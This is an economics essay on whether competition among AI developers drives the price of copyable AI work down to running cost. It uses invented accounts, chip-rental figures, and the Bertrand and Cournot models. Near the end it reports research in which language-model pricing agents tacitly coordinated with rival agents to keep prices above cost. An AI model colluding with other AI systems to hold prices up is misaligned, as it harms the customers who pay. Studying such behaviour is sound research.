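# Whether competition erodes AI developers' profits once models can be copied

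## Copyable workers and the argument that profits will vanish

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell their output, which includes text, computer code and, increasingly, whole pieces of work that a person would otherwise do. A model is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy. Some economists, investors and commentators have concluded that competition will push the price of AI work down to the cost of running the models, leaving developers little or no return on their development spending. Others point to the developers' fast-growing revenue and think this conclusion is wrong, or at least premature. The dispute matters because profits pay for the next model and for work on safety, and give power to whoever keeps them.

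Training a model produces a file of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model to produce output, which is called *inference*. Sellers charge for inference by the *token*, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. *Compute* means the chips, and the time on them, that training and inference need. A *copy* is one running instance of a model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that weights are a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else. Compute is rival, because a copy works only while it occupies chips and draws power, and those chips cannot do another job at the same time.

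A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given time. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Inference providers* run models, often open-weight ones from other developers, and sell access to them.

### Three meanings of copying

Cheap copying does not by itself destroy a developer's profits, because the developer is still the only seller of its model and sets the price however many copies it runs. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, imagined OpenAI going from roughly 10 million AI laborers in 2026 to 100 million a year later and a billion the year after that, if current trends hold. OpenAI would still be the only seller of that labor. Business software also costs nothing to copy, yet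 its makers have kept 75% or more of their revenue after direct costs for decades, according to *Up the Stack*, a mid-2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur on the economics of AI companies.

An *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can also start further copies to share a job. In a sponsor's message for xAI's Grok Bot, Dwarkesh described asking a recruiting agent to find him a video editor. It started a handful of subagents, which went through his emails and messages, read the end credits of documentaries he liked, and worked out who edited for YouTubers he admired. These extra copies use more tokens, which somebody pays for, so they add to demand without bringing a new competitor into the market.

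Competition changes when a rival obtains the same model or one as good. The rival may download open weights, get leaked or stolen ones, train an equivalent model from scratch, or use *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh that a newcomer can easily start selling a model service by getting a rack of Nvidia chips, downloading the weights of Kimi (a family of Chinese open-weight models), installing free serving software and listing the service on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. He said the newcomer's revenue would soon exceed its compute costs.

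The argument that profits will vanish depends on rivals having copies. Cheap copying determines how low the price of AI work could go, but the price would fall that far only if rivals compete.

### One set of invented accounts

Suppose a developer rents chips and sells AI work for $5 an hour. It sells 100 million hours a year, and each hour costs it $2 in compute and power.

| Item | $ million a year |
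|---|---|
| Revenue (100 million hours at $5) | 500 |
| Direct cost of serving customers (100 million hours at $2) | −200 |
| Gross profit | 300 |
| Research and training | −220 |
| Sales, administration and offices | −30 |
| Operating profit | 50 |
| Normal return on $500 million of capital, at 10% | −50 |
| Economic profit | 0 |

The *marginal cost*, the cost of supplying one more unit, is $2. The *markup*, price divided by marginal cost, is 2.5. Research, training and overheads are *fixed costs*, which total $250 million however many hours the developer sells. Its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60%. *Operating profit* is revenue less all running costs, including research and training, before financing items and tax. *Economic profit* also subtracts the normal return on capital, here the $50 million investors could have earned on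 an equally risky investment.

So a developer can have a gross margin of 60% and still make no economic profit. It is still viable, because its investors earn the going rate of return, but they earn only that rate.

To economists, *rent* is income beyond what is needed to keep an input in use. The input's owner earns it because the input is scarce or protected. If the owner of the chips would keep supplying them for $1.20 per hour of AI work but collects $2, the extra 80 cents is rent. In this example, the rent comes to $80 million a year, which the developer records as a cost.

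If the price falls to $2, gross profit disappears and the developer loses its entire $250 million of fixed costs, however many hours it sells. If the price falls only to $3 and customers respond by buying three times as many hours, gross profit is still $300 million and investors earn the same as before. A falling price is therefore weak evidence of falling profit, because profit depends on the gap between price and marginal cost and on the number of hours sold.

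Higher sales volume can make up for low margins only up to a point. Companies are estimated to put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that recovering this investment over five years at a net margin of 5% would require revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's present output.

Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a July 2026 essay, explains that open weights are free only in the sense that the user skips the research and development; serving customers still costs money. In the example, a rival that downloads the weights avoids the $220 million development cost but still pays $2 an hour to serve customers. It could profit by charging $2.50 an hour, a price that would ruin the developer.

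### The argument, premise by premise

1. Sellers can supply extra AI workers at little more than running cost.
2. Several rivals sell close substitutes.
3. Those rivals compete on price and have capacity to spare.
4. Developers own nothing else that is scarce.

Therefore the price of AI work falls to running cost, and developers cannot recover what they spent on research and training.

Competition erodes profits through undercutting. If one seller charges $5 for something that costs $2 to supply, another can gain by charging $4, and a third by charging $3. Prices stop falling when nobody can go lower without losing money on each sale. Undercutting works because of *commoditization*, in which buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and choose by price.

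The first premise is about running cost, which is well above zero. *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, a short 2026 version of the argument by thomaaaskirk, treats this as the difference between AI and ordinary software. The relevant cost is that of a finished task, and token prices can be a misleading guide to it. In July 2026 Kimi K3 sold for $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's Sol, but Stratechery noted reports that Kimi used so many more tokens per answer that the saving disappeared. The premise would fail if every added AI worker needed something expensive besides compute, such as an engineer to fit it into the customer's business or a person to check its output.

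A good deal of evidence suggests that competing models are close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra reported that in November 2024 users comparing answers from the first- and fourth-ranked developers' models would prefer the leader's only about 58% of the time. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, cites a Stanford index in which the gap between open and proprietary models on a similar ranking shrank from 8% to 1.7% in one year. Much work also does not need the best model. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models eventually to handle 95% of business queries, though this is one person's forecast and the remaining 5% of queries may be the most valuable. The premise that models are close substitutes would fail if a developer had a lead in quality that customers would pay for and rivals could not close. thomaaaskirk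 thinks today's leaders can hold such a lead only while progress stays fast, because distillation lets followers catch up as soon as progress slows.

The argument assumes that sellers have spare capacity, and this assumption was doubtful in mid-2026. A seller whose chips are all busy cannot take on a rival's customers, so it has no reason to cut its price. Stratechery judged that the usual analysis of commodity markets did not yet apply to frontier models, because compute was short and demand exceeded supply. The third premise would fail if the shortage lasted or if sellers colluded to keep prices up. Narayanan and Kapur accept that there may be a shortage but expect investment and better algorithms to end it. They consider collusion very unlikely because of competition from cheaper models just behind the frontier.

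The fourth premise is broad, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it. A developer might have data or patents that nobody else has, lower running costs, or a product with a high *switching cost*, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. Stratechery gives the example of three suppliers of an identical good, each able to make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, all three sell at that price. The cheapest supplier earns $10 per unit, the next earns $5, and the most expensive earns nothing and eventually fails if it has fixed costs to pay. Price therefore falls only to the running cost of the most expensive supplier that the market still needs. Stratechery suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably among the cheapest suppliers of frontier-quality work. If so, they could keep some profit even in a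 market where buyers cared only about price.

### From the "no moat" memo to the 2026 price war

The argument's first prominent statement was an internal Google memo from early April 2023. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, identified the writer as Luke Sernau. Buffett, an investor, uses *moat* to mean whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business, such as a patent, a trusted brand or the lower costs that come with size. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo at SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it.

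Sernau was reacting to the leak of LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights had appeared on the internet in early March 2023, within a week of its launch. Within a few weeks, outsiders had trained it to follow instructions and made it run on a laptop. A group from several universities had used it to build a chatbot, Vicuna, for $300. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce" and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality.

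Sernau's evidence was too weak to support his conclusion. The comparison that rated Vicuna level with Google's chatbot used another AI model as the judge, a method he himself called suspect. The $300 covered only the adaptation of a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense. Outsiders had made adaptation cheap, but only organizations with a great deal of compute could train a frontier model.

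The number of such organizations still grew. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models that surpassed its original version. They reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods undercut one another down to marginal cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on key tests at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote the following month that Nvidia's market value had dropped by about $600 billion in a day.

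By 2026 both sides had better evidence, but it was mixed. Patel of SemiAnalysis, who had published the memo while rejecting it, told Dwarkesh that Anthropic could turn $10 of inference capacity into as much as $50 of revenue. That ratio of five to one is double the one in the invented accounts, though it leaves out research and training. A price war followed in September. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported that OpenAI had halved the price of two models for its top business customers and that Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than its predecessor. Usage was rising steeply as prices fell, and Citadel Securities found that total spending on AI was increasing. Those reports fit the $3 case in the accounts at least as well as the $2 case.

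Nicolas (2026) writes in *The moat is moot* that the memo's title was still the main argument against the developers' valuations in December. He agrees with the critics that any given level of capability quickly becomes cheap, but argues that a developer needs to stay ahead, which is different from having a position it can defend. Narayanan and Kapur say both camps read too much into the latest quarter. They expect the price of bare inference to approach marginal cost in the long run, and developers to protect their profits by selling products and services that customers find hard to leave.

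### Value created and value captured

AI work can be valuable even if competition eliminates developers' profits. Suppose an hour of it saves a customer $30 in wages and uses $2 of compute, creating $28 of value. At a price of $5, the customer keeps $25 of that value and the developer gets $3 toward its fixed costs. If the price falls to $2, the customer keeps all $28. The lower price probably also adds value, because customers will buy AI work for jobs that were not worth $5 to them.

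Narayanan and Kapur base their argument on this distinction. They expect AI to create enormous value and ask whether developers can capture even a small percentage of it. They cite airlines as one precedent, since businesses of every kind have gained from cheap flights while airlines' net margins are typically 2–4%. A highly profitable developer may also be capturing only a modest share. Patel, though confident in Anthropic's margins, told Dwarkesh that most of the value so far goes to users. His example was Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, which he believes makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns by selling them. Suppliers can also take a share. If chips are scarce, their owners can raise the $2, and the customer or the developer keeps less of the $30.

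## What it costs to run one more AI worker

The premise that sellers can supply extra AI workers for little more than the cost of running them predates today's AI models. Economists first analyzed it for copied human minds, and later for any machine that can do human work. Their analyses show what must be true for cheap copying to make labor cheap, and who then receives the income.

### Hanson's copied minds

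In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined engineers learning to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone could build AI from scratch. He later called such a mind an *em*, short for emulation. A copy of an em has the original's skills, so it needs no upbringing or schooling and can start work at once.

In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer. The copy would have to earn enough to live on, and perhaps to repay a loan for its hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she has a reason to agree, and each new lawyer pushes wages down. Copying stops when the wage nears the lowest amount that any one capable em lawyer will accept. By then, a large share of all lawyers may be copies of her. The result holds even if most ems refuse to be copied, provided the willing ones are too numerous to conspire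 to keep wages up.

Hanson developed the idea in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan in his Econlib review, wages fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware" that runs an em. Hanson adds there that talent would stop earning a premium. The best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst, so their pay would differ only by the cost of training.

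In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the wage as a sum of three parts:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware
- the cost of training, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job

If training costs $10 million, a thousand copies must each earn back $10,000, but a million copies only $10 each. In Hanson's calculation, developers recover the cost of training, since nobody would train a competing model without expecting to. The argument that developers' profits will vanish goes further than Hanson because it counts only the cost of hardware.

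In 1994, Hanson allowed that sellers of trained ems might charge well above marginal cost, as software companies do, and that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make in order to control the price. The developer of a closed model is in much the same position as such a family. Hanson also expected pirated ems, which correspond to leaked weights, and told io9 that some ems would let anyone copy them, as with open weights. So even in his scenario, the price of a copy's work depends on who controls the copying.

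In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan objected that Hanson greatly overstates how much a world of ems would differ from a world of AI in general. He argued that employers would choose to copy the most "robot-like" people, such as humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, the conclusion about wages depends little on human psychology and applies fairly well to AI. One difference is that today's AI models do not negotiate a minimum wage. The companies that run them decide how many copies to run and what to charge.

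Hanson put the argument into equations in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output in his simplest model is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, so one such machine is as good as one person. Investors put their money into whichever kind of computer earns more. Once intelligent machines are worth building, competition among investors therefore sets the wage at

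wage = (I − ln′P) × P

where P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate and ln′P is the rate at which the price changes, which is negative when computers get cheaper. The formula gives the rent that covers the owner's interest and the computer's loss of value. Suppose a computer costs $10,000, the interest rate is 10%, and computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed. The rent is then about $4,500 a year, and a person who does the same work can earn no more than that. As computers get cheaper, the wage falls with them.

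The model assumes competitive wages, a constant interest rate, and factories that can produce intelligent machines instantly. With Hanson's numbers, annual economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45%. Wages may fall below what a human needs to live on, but people's incomes can still rise quickly if they keep a fixed share of the capital.

Hanson's exponents for labor, ordinary computers and other capital add up to 0.77, so paying for these inputs at competitive rates leaves 23% of output unassigned. That remainder could go to landowners, patent holders or the owners of the software.

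### Restrepo's price for human work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. For each type of work he writes

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the human labor, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. He assumes that α is finite for every type of work and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

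He then divides work into two groups. The economy cannot keep growing unless it gets more *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. It can keep growing without more *supplementary* work, which may include crafts and hospitality. In the long run AI does all types of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves:

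wage = A × CEU

A is the value that one unit of compute produces. CEU, for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace a person at the task that takes the most compute to automate. People whose work AI has not taken over earn less than A × CEU, because at a higher wage it would be profitable to automate their work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, read the paper as a formal version of the argument that even an AGI has opportunity costs. Compute used to replace a hotel clerk cannot also be used to work on fusion energy.

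In Restrepo's model, output grows with compute while the compute needed to replace a person stays fixed, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. AI developers get nothing because he assumes that AGI is a recipe everyone can use and that workers and compute owners are paid what they add to output. Doubling all inputs doubles output in his model, so those payments use up all of it.

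Treating the technology itself as free makes sense in a model of an efficient economy. Korinek and Vipra point out that the efficient price for a trained model is zero, because one person's use of the weights doesn't limit anyone else's. But a private company can still charge for access. Restrepo's result is therefore good evidence of what AI labor costs when every seller has the technology, but we can't use it to conclude that every seller will have it.

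### A cost per human hour

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and processes 1.8 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1.67, and a job that takes 2 million tokens costs $3.33. If that job replaces eight hours of human work, the AI costs about $0.42 for each hour of human work it replaces.

The rent is realistic for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual deals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53.

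The throughput is plausible too. In July 2026 a very large operator paid about $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*. On the same basis, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running that open-weight model on an H100 at $0.59 per million tokens. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per million tokens gives about 2 million tokens an hour, counting both the text the model reads and what it writes. Running the same model on Nvidia's newer GB200 costs $0.082 per million tokens.

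DeepSeek's own figures are higher. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the company used an average of about 227 servers, with eight chips each, over one day in February 2025. DeepSeek said the servers generated 168 billion tokens that day, or nearly 4 million per chip-hour.

The figure of 2 million tokens per job is only illustrative, and it varies the most in practice. A job that takes ten times as many tokens costs $4.17 per human hour instead of $0.42. If the chip has work only half the time, the $0.42 rises to $0.83.

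Faster answers cost more per token, because a chip keeps that cost low by serving many requests at once and must serve fewer to answer each one faster. In SemiAnalysis' figures for Kimi, a GB200 system handling about 1,200 requests at a time costs $0.058 per million tokens. At about 27 requests, each answered much faster, it costs $0.705. A twelvefold increase would raise the cost in the example from $0.42 to $5 per human hour. Very high speeds may not be possible at all. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, no chip with results could give each user 200 tokens a second when running DeepSeek V4 Pro on long, many-step tasks.

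The premise is well supported for desk work of this kind, because the compute costs less than a human worker in a rich country even after several unfavorable changes to the assumptions.

### When chips are scarce

The example so far takes the $3 rent as given. The *engineering cost* of a chip-hour is the cost of owning, housing and powering the chip for that hour. The *opportunity cost* of a chip-hour is what it would earn in its best alternative use. The two are close when chips are plentiful, because owners of idle chips compete for customers, but the opportunity cost can be far higher when chips are scarce.

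Suppose a customer would pay $400 for the eight-hour job. One chip-hour completes 0.9 of that job, so a seller of AI work could pay up to $360 per chip-hour without losing money. The table shows the same job at four chip-hour prices.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost per million tokens | Cost of the job | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.17 (owner's cost) | $0.65 | $1.30 | $0.16 |
| $3 | $1.67 | $3.33 | $0.42 |
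| $36 | $20 | $40 | $5 |
| $360 | $200 | $400 | $50 |

When a chip rents for $360 an hour instead of $3, AI labor is expensive, even though copying the model is still free and the chip uses no more power. Sellers of AI work make no profit on it, and the chip's owner receives the extra $357 an hour.

The rent reaches $360 only if there are too few chips for all the $400 jobs, because the least valuable job that still gets a chip sets the price. Suppose there are enough chips for all the $400 jobs and some $40 jobs. Sellers serving the $40 jobs can pay at most $36 an hour for a chip, and competition sets that rent for everyone. A customer with a $400 job then pays $40 and keeps $360 of the value.

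Rents in 2026 were well above engineering cost but far below $360. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although the market had expected newer chips to push the price down. Nvidia's B200 cost a large operator about $1.73 an hour to own in July. Its implied rental price on 28 November was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

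Rental prices rose mostly for the newest chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that their median posted price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips got cheaper. The mix of listings changed over that time, so these figures are only a rough guide.

SemiAnalysis argued that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm sells data on this market and helps AI companies find chips, and it based the estimate partly on its own use of AI tools. The reasoning is sound if the customers who would cut back first get similar returns.

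AI developers can collect some of this scarcity income themselves. They often rent chips for four or five years at a time, and a developer that agreed to pay $2 an hour gains $1 an hour when the market price rises to $3. But it would gain the same dollar by subletting the chips, as some renters have done. Because the income comes from a good chip contract, a company with no model could earn it too.

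Scarce chips also protect human wages. In the example, replacing an hour of human work takes 0.14 of a chip-hour. By Restrepo's reasoning, a person competing with the AI can therefore earn at most $0.42 an hour when chips rent for $3 an hour, and $50 when they rent for $360. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that his long-run results describe a world with abundant compute. If a lack of compute is holding automation back, Restrepo expects the value of compute to start high and fall as more chips arrive.

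Other inputs may stay scarce for longer. Restrepo finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI, but he accepts that the proof fails if production also needs another scarce input, such as land or energy. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that wages could then fall below subsistence. The same shortages would keep AI expensive to run, since data centers need land and energy.

### Jobs that need more than compute

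Some AI models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token costs money. This makes a job more expensive but doesn't make the worker harder to copy. At $1.67 per million tokens, the $400 job would break even at 240 million tokens, 120 times the number assumed above.

High prices for reasoning models do not prove that they are costly to run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that reasoning models sold for about 31 times as much per token as other models, on average. Du took the far lower price of DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the premium came from market power. DeepSeek's disclosure suggests that R1's low price did not mean it was sold at a loss, since revenue at that price would have covered the chip rental several times over.

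Human checking is a bigger problem for the premise. If a person paid $50 an hour needs two hours to check each job that would take a human eight hours, checking costs $100 per job and compute costs $3.33. The AI therefore costs about $13 for each hour of human work it does, and halving the price of compute would lower that by less than 2%. A checker who works eight hours a day can check four jobs, so a million such jobs a day need 250,000 checkers, however many copies of the model are available.

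Based on his model, Restrepo expects that if AI progresses task by task, people whose tasks it cannot yet do will earn large premiums until it learns the last of those tasks. People who check AI's work would be among them. Where software can do the checking, as when a program has to pass automatic tests, the cost of another AI worker falls back to little more than compute.

Physical work also requires machines, such as robot arms or trucks, which copying the weights does not produce. A robot that costs $60,000 and lasts 20,000 working hours adds $3 an hour, about seven times the compute cost in the example. Running the AI faster may also help little because, as Hanson noted, most physical processes run at speeds that suit humans. He expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'. Restrepo assumes that AI can control whatever machines a job needs and counts compute and energy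 as a single input. He does not count the cost of building the robots separately, so his model probably makes physical work look easier to copy than it is.

In some jobs the law requires a licensed person, such as a doctor who must sign a prescription. The two economists' models lead to different results for these jobs. More compute does not satisfy the legal requirement, though it may satisfy patients. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch", because few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child.

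In one version of his 2001 model, Hanson assumed that customers insist on human service for some jobs. A licensing law would have the same effect in his equations. Labor's share of output then stops falling at, say, 5%, and human wages rise with the economy. The economy doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months if machines can do every job.

Supervision rules can matter more to developers than the price of chips. If a professional who charges $200 an hour must spend 15 minutes approving each job, the approval costs $50, or 15 times as much as the compute. If the rules let the same person approve ten jobs in those 15 minutes, approval would cost $5 per job.

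## When competition pushes prices down to cost

Running cost sets the lowest price a seller can afford to charge. How close the market price comes to it depends on how sellers compete. The two classic economic models of competition among a few firms give very different prices for the same product made at the same cost. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to produce. Joseph Bertrand criticized that model in 1883 and had firms choose their prices instead.

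### Two sellers with identical models

Suppose two developers have identical models that each cost $5 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to serve. Nobody buys at $11 per million tokens, and each dollar off that price adds a quadrillion tokens (a billion lots of a million) to yearly demand. Buyers therefore want 6 quadrillion tokens a year at $5 and 9 quadrillion at $2.

If both firms charge $5, they split the market, and each makes a gross profit of $9 billion after serving costs, or $4 billion after training costs. But if one firm cuts its price to $4.99, it gets every customer and nearly doubles its gross profit. Its rival now has no customers and does better by charging $4.98. Both firms have the same reason to undercut each other at every price above $2. At $2, neither firm can gain by cutting further, and a firm that raised its price would sell nothing. Economists call this the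 Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost.

At a price of $2, both firms lose the entire $5 billion they spent on training. That loss does not stop the price war, because the money is already spent whatever a firm charges, and any sale above $2 recovers a little of it. Bertrand's model can describe a few months of competition between two finished AI models, but not an industry that keeps training new ones, because investors who expected a price of $2 would not fund the next $5 billion.

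The result also depends on equal serving costs. A firm that could serve a million tokens for $1.50 would charge just under $2, take the whole market and keep almost 50 cents on each million tokens. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proves a similar result for a proposed platform on which inference providers bid to answer users' queries. The platform learns which providers meet a quality standard and sends nearly all queries to the cheapest of them. That provider's average profit per query settles at the difference between its cost and that of the next-cheapest qualified provider.

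### Ways out of the price war

One of the two firms may give up. The survivor would then charge $6.50, the most profitable price for a single seller in this example, and earn about $15 billion a year after paying for training. A newcomer could see that profit but would expect the price to fall back to $2 once it had spent $5 billion on its own model, so the survivor might remain the only seller for a long time.

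A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve it at lower cost than several could. Prominent legal scholars and economists worry that AI may be such a market, because one training run costs less than two, according to *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article that disputes the idea. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), the economist Hal Varian gave reasons to doubt that one firm's lead lasts in technology markets. Firms compete hard to become the biggest, which gives customers low prices in the meantime, and a smaller firm can quickly overtake the leader when the market is growing at, say, 40% a year. WordStar and WordPerfect, for example, each dominated word processing and later lost their lead. In AI, Korinek and Vipra noted that xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough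 money could still catch up in 2024.

Firms can also keep prices above cost by selling models that differ, even if buyers' preferences between them are modest. Suppose total sales are fixed and buyers' preferences are spread evenly, from paying up to $1 extra for the first firm's model to paying up to $1 extra for the second's. Both firms then charge $3, which is 50% above their cost of $2. If one firm cut its price to $2.50, its market share would rise from a half to three quarters, but its margin on each sale would halve, so its profit would fall.

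Differences between models protect a seller better with some customers than with others. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a pricing model by the economist Alex Smolin and two coauthors. In that model, when a cheap open-source rival enters, users who get little value from AI switch to it, and users who get a lot stay with the premium product. The premium seller does best by cutting prices for users in between.

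Rivals that compete every day may also learn not to undercut each other. At $5, each firm in the example makes about $25 million a day before training costs. A firm that undercuts its rival also takes the rival's $25 million a day until the rival responds. If the rival matches the cut the next day and the price then falls to $2, the first firm has gained an extra $25 million once and given up about $9 billion a year. Economists call this restraint *tacit coordination* because the firms don't have to communicate to maintain it.

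Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, let language models set prices in a repeated Bertrand game, where standard learning algorithms usually end up near marginal cost. Language models that saw the history of rivals' prices and posted one price each period could keep prices above cost when they played against each other. In some mixed markets they set a high price and then regularly undercut it to win sales, and both sellers still stayed above cost. The experiment shows that AI companies could keep prices up without a secret agreement, but it does not show that any of them are doing so. Coordination gets harder with more sellers, and many companies sell models only slightly behind the frontier. Each additional seller reduces the others' share of the profit from high prices but not the reward for undercutting.

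### When firms must build before they sell

A firm that undercuts its rival needs enough capacity to serve the customers it wins. At $4.99, the price cutter in the example needs chips for 6 quadrillion tokens a year instead of 3. In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) model two firms that choose their capacities at the same time, learn what the other has built, and then both set prices. Under mild assumptions about demand, the firms end up with Cournot's price and quantities, even though they compete on price as in Bertrand's model.

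The $2 in the example is roughly the cost of building capacity, since most of it pays for chips. Each firm builds enough capacity for 3 quadrillion tokens, and the price that sells all 6 quadrillion is $5. Neither firm gains by cutting its price, because it already sells everything it can produce. A firm that raised its price to $6 would sell only 2 quadrillion tokens, and its revenue would fall from $15 billion to $12 billion. A firm that built capacity for 4 quadrillion would push the price down to $4 and make $8 billion before training costs instead of $9 billion.

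This protection disappears if the firms overbuild. If each had enough chips to serve the whole market, the price would fall below even $2, because the firms would already have paid for the chips and any price above the cost of electricity would bring in cash. Kreps and Scheinkman found that for some capacities in between, each firm keeps changing its price unpredictably, and the firm with more capacity charges more on average.

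Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, since the answer depends on details such as the order in which firms make decisions. They did not claim to describe any real industry. In AI, the largest developers commit to much of their capacity well in advance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. He said nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought $1 trillion of compute for a year and took in only $800 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that he was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because of this risk.

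Such caution keeps prices up even without a chip shortage. New data centers can end a shortage, but in the example everyone willing to pay $5 is already served, and the firms have no reason to build the extra capacity that would bring the price down to $2. The Cournot result holds only if sellers cannot add capacity quickly. If plenty of idle chips were available to rent by the hour, a price cutter could serve all the customers it won, and the market would behave more as Bertrand described.

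### How much a few sellers can charge

In Cournot's model, a firm keeps adding output until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs. The extra unit earns the market price, but it also slightly lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. In symbols,

price + x × P′ = cost

where x is the firm's output, P′ is the change in price caused by one more unit (a negative number), and cost is marginal cost. If n equal firms share the market, this becomes

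(price − cost) / price = 1 / (n × elasticity)

*Elasticity* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With three firms and an illustrative elasticity of 1.1, the right-hand side of the formula is 1/(3 × 1.1), or about 0.30. Cost is about 70% of the price, so the price is about 1.43 times cost. The table applies the formula to a serving cost of $2.

| Number of equal sellers | Price per million tokens | Price ÷ cost | Gross margin |
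|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22.00 | 11.00 | 91% |
| 2 | $3.67 | 1.83 | 45% |
| 3 | $2.87 | 1.43 | 30% |
| 4 | $2.59 | 1.29 | 23% |
| 16 | $2.12 | 1.06 | 6% |

These prices depend heavily on the elasticity of demand. Three sellers would charge $2.40 if the elasticity were 2, and $6 if it were 0.5. Customers who can easily do without the work AI does, or get it done another way, therefore pay less than customers who depend on AI.

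The three sellers' 30% margin still has to cover training. Suppose customers spend $50 billion a year on these models, and a year's training costs each developer $5 billion, including a normal return for investors. Each of the three would take in $16.7 billion and have about $5 billion left after serving costs, just enough to pay for training. If a fourth joined, revenue per developer and margins would both fall, leaving each with only about $2.8 billion for training, and one would have to leave. If training costs rose to $20 billion and customer spending stayed the same, only one developer could stay in the market.

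When firms can enter and leave freely, a developer can charge more than running cost and recover its training costs, yet earn almost no economic profit. The argument that profits will vanish is therefore wrong about the price, which doesn't have to fall all the way to running cost.

### Does AI fit Bertrand or Cournot?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that model inference meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests. Apple, by contrast, keeps its margins high partly by refusing to compete on measurable qualities such as processor speed. New research methods spread quickly, so the leading AI developers have similar costs. Each can serve the whole market, whereas many nineteenth-century railroads had a local monopoly. Sellers can change prices at will, and routing software lets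 customers switch models easily.

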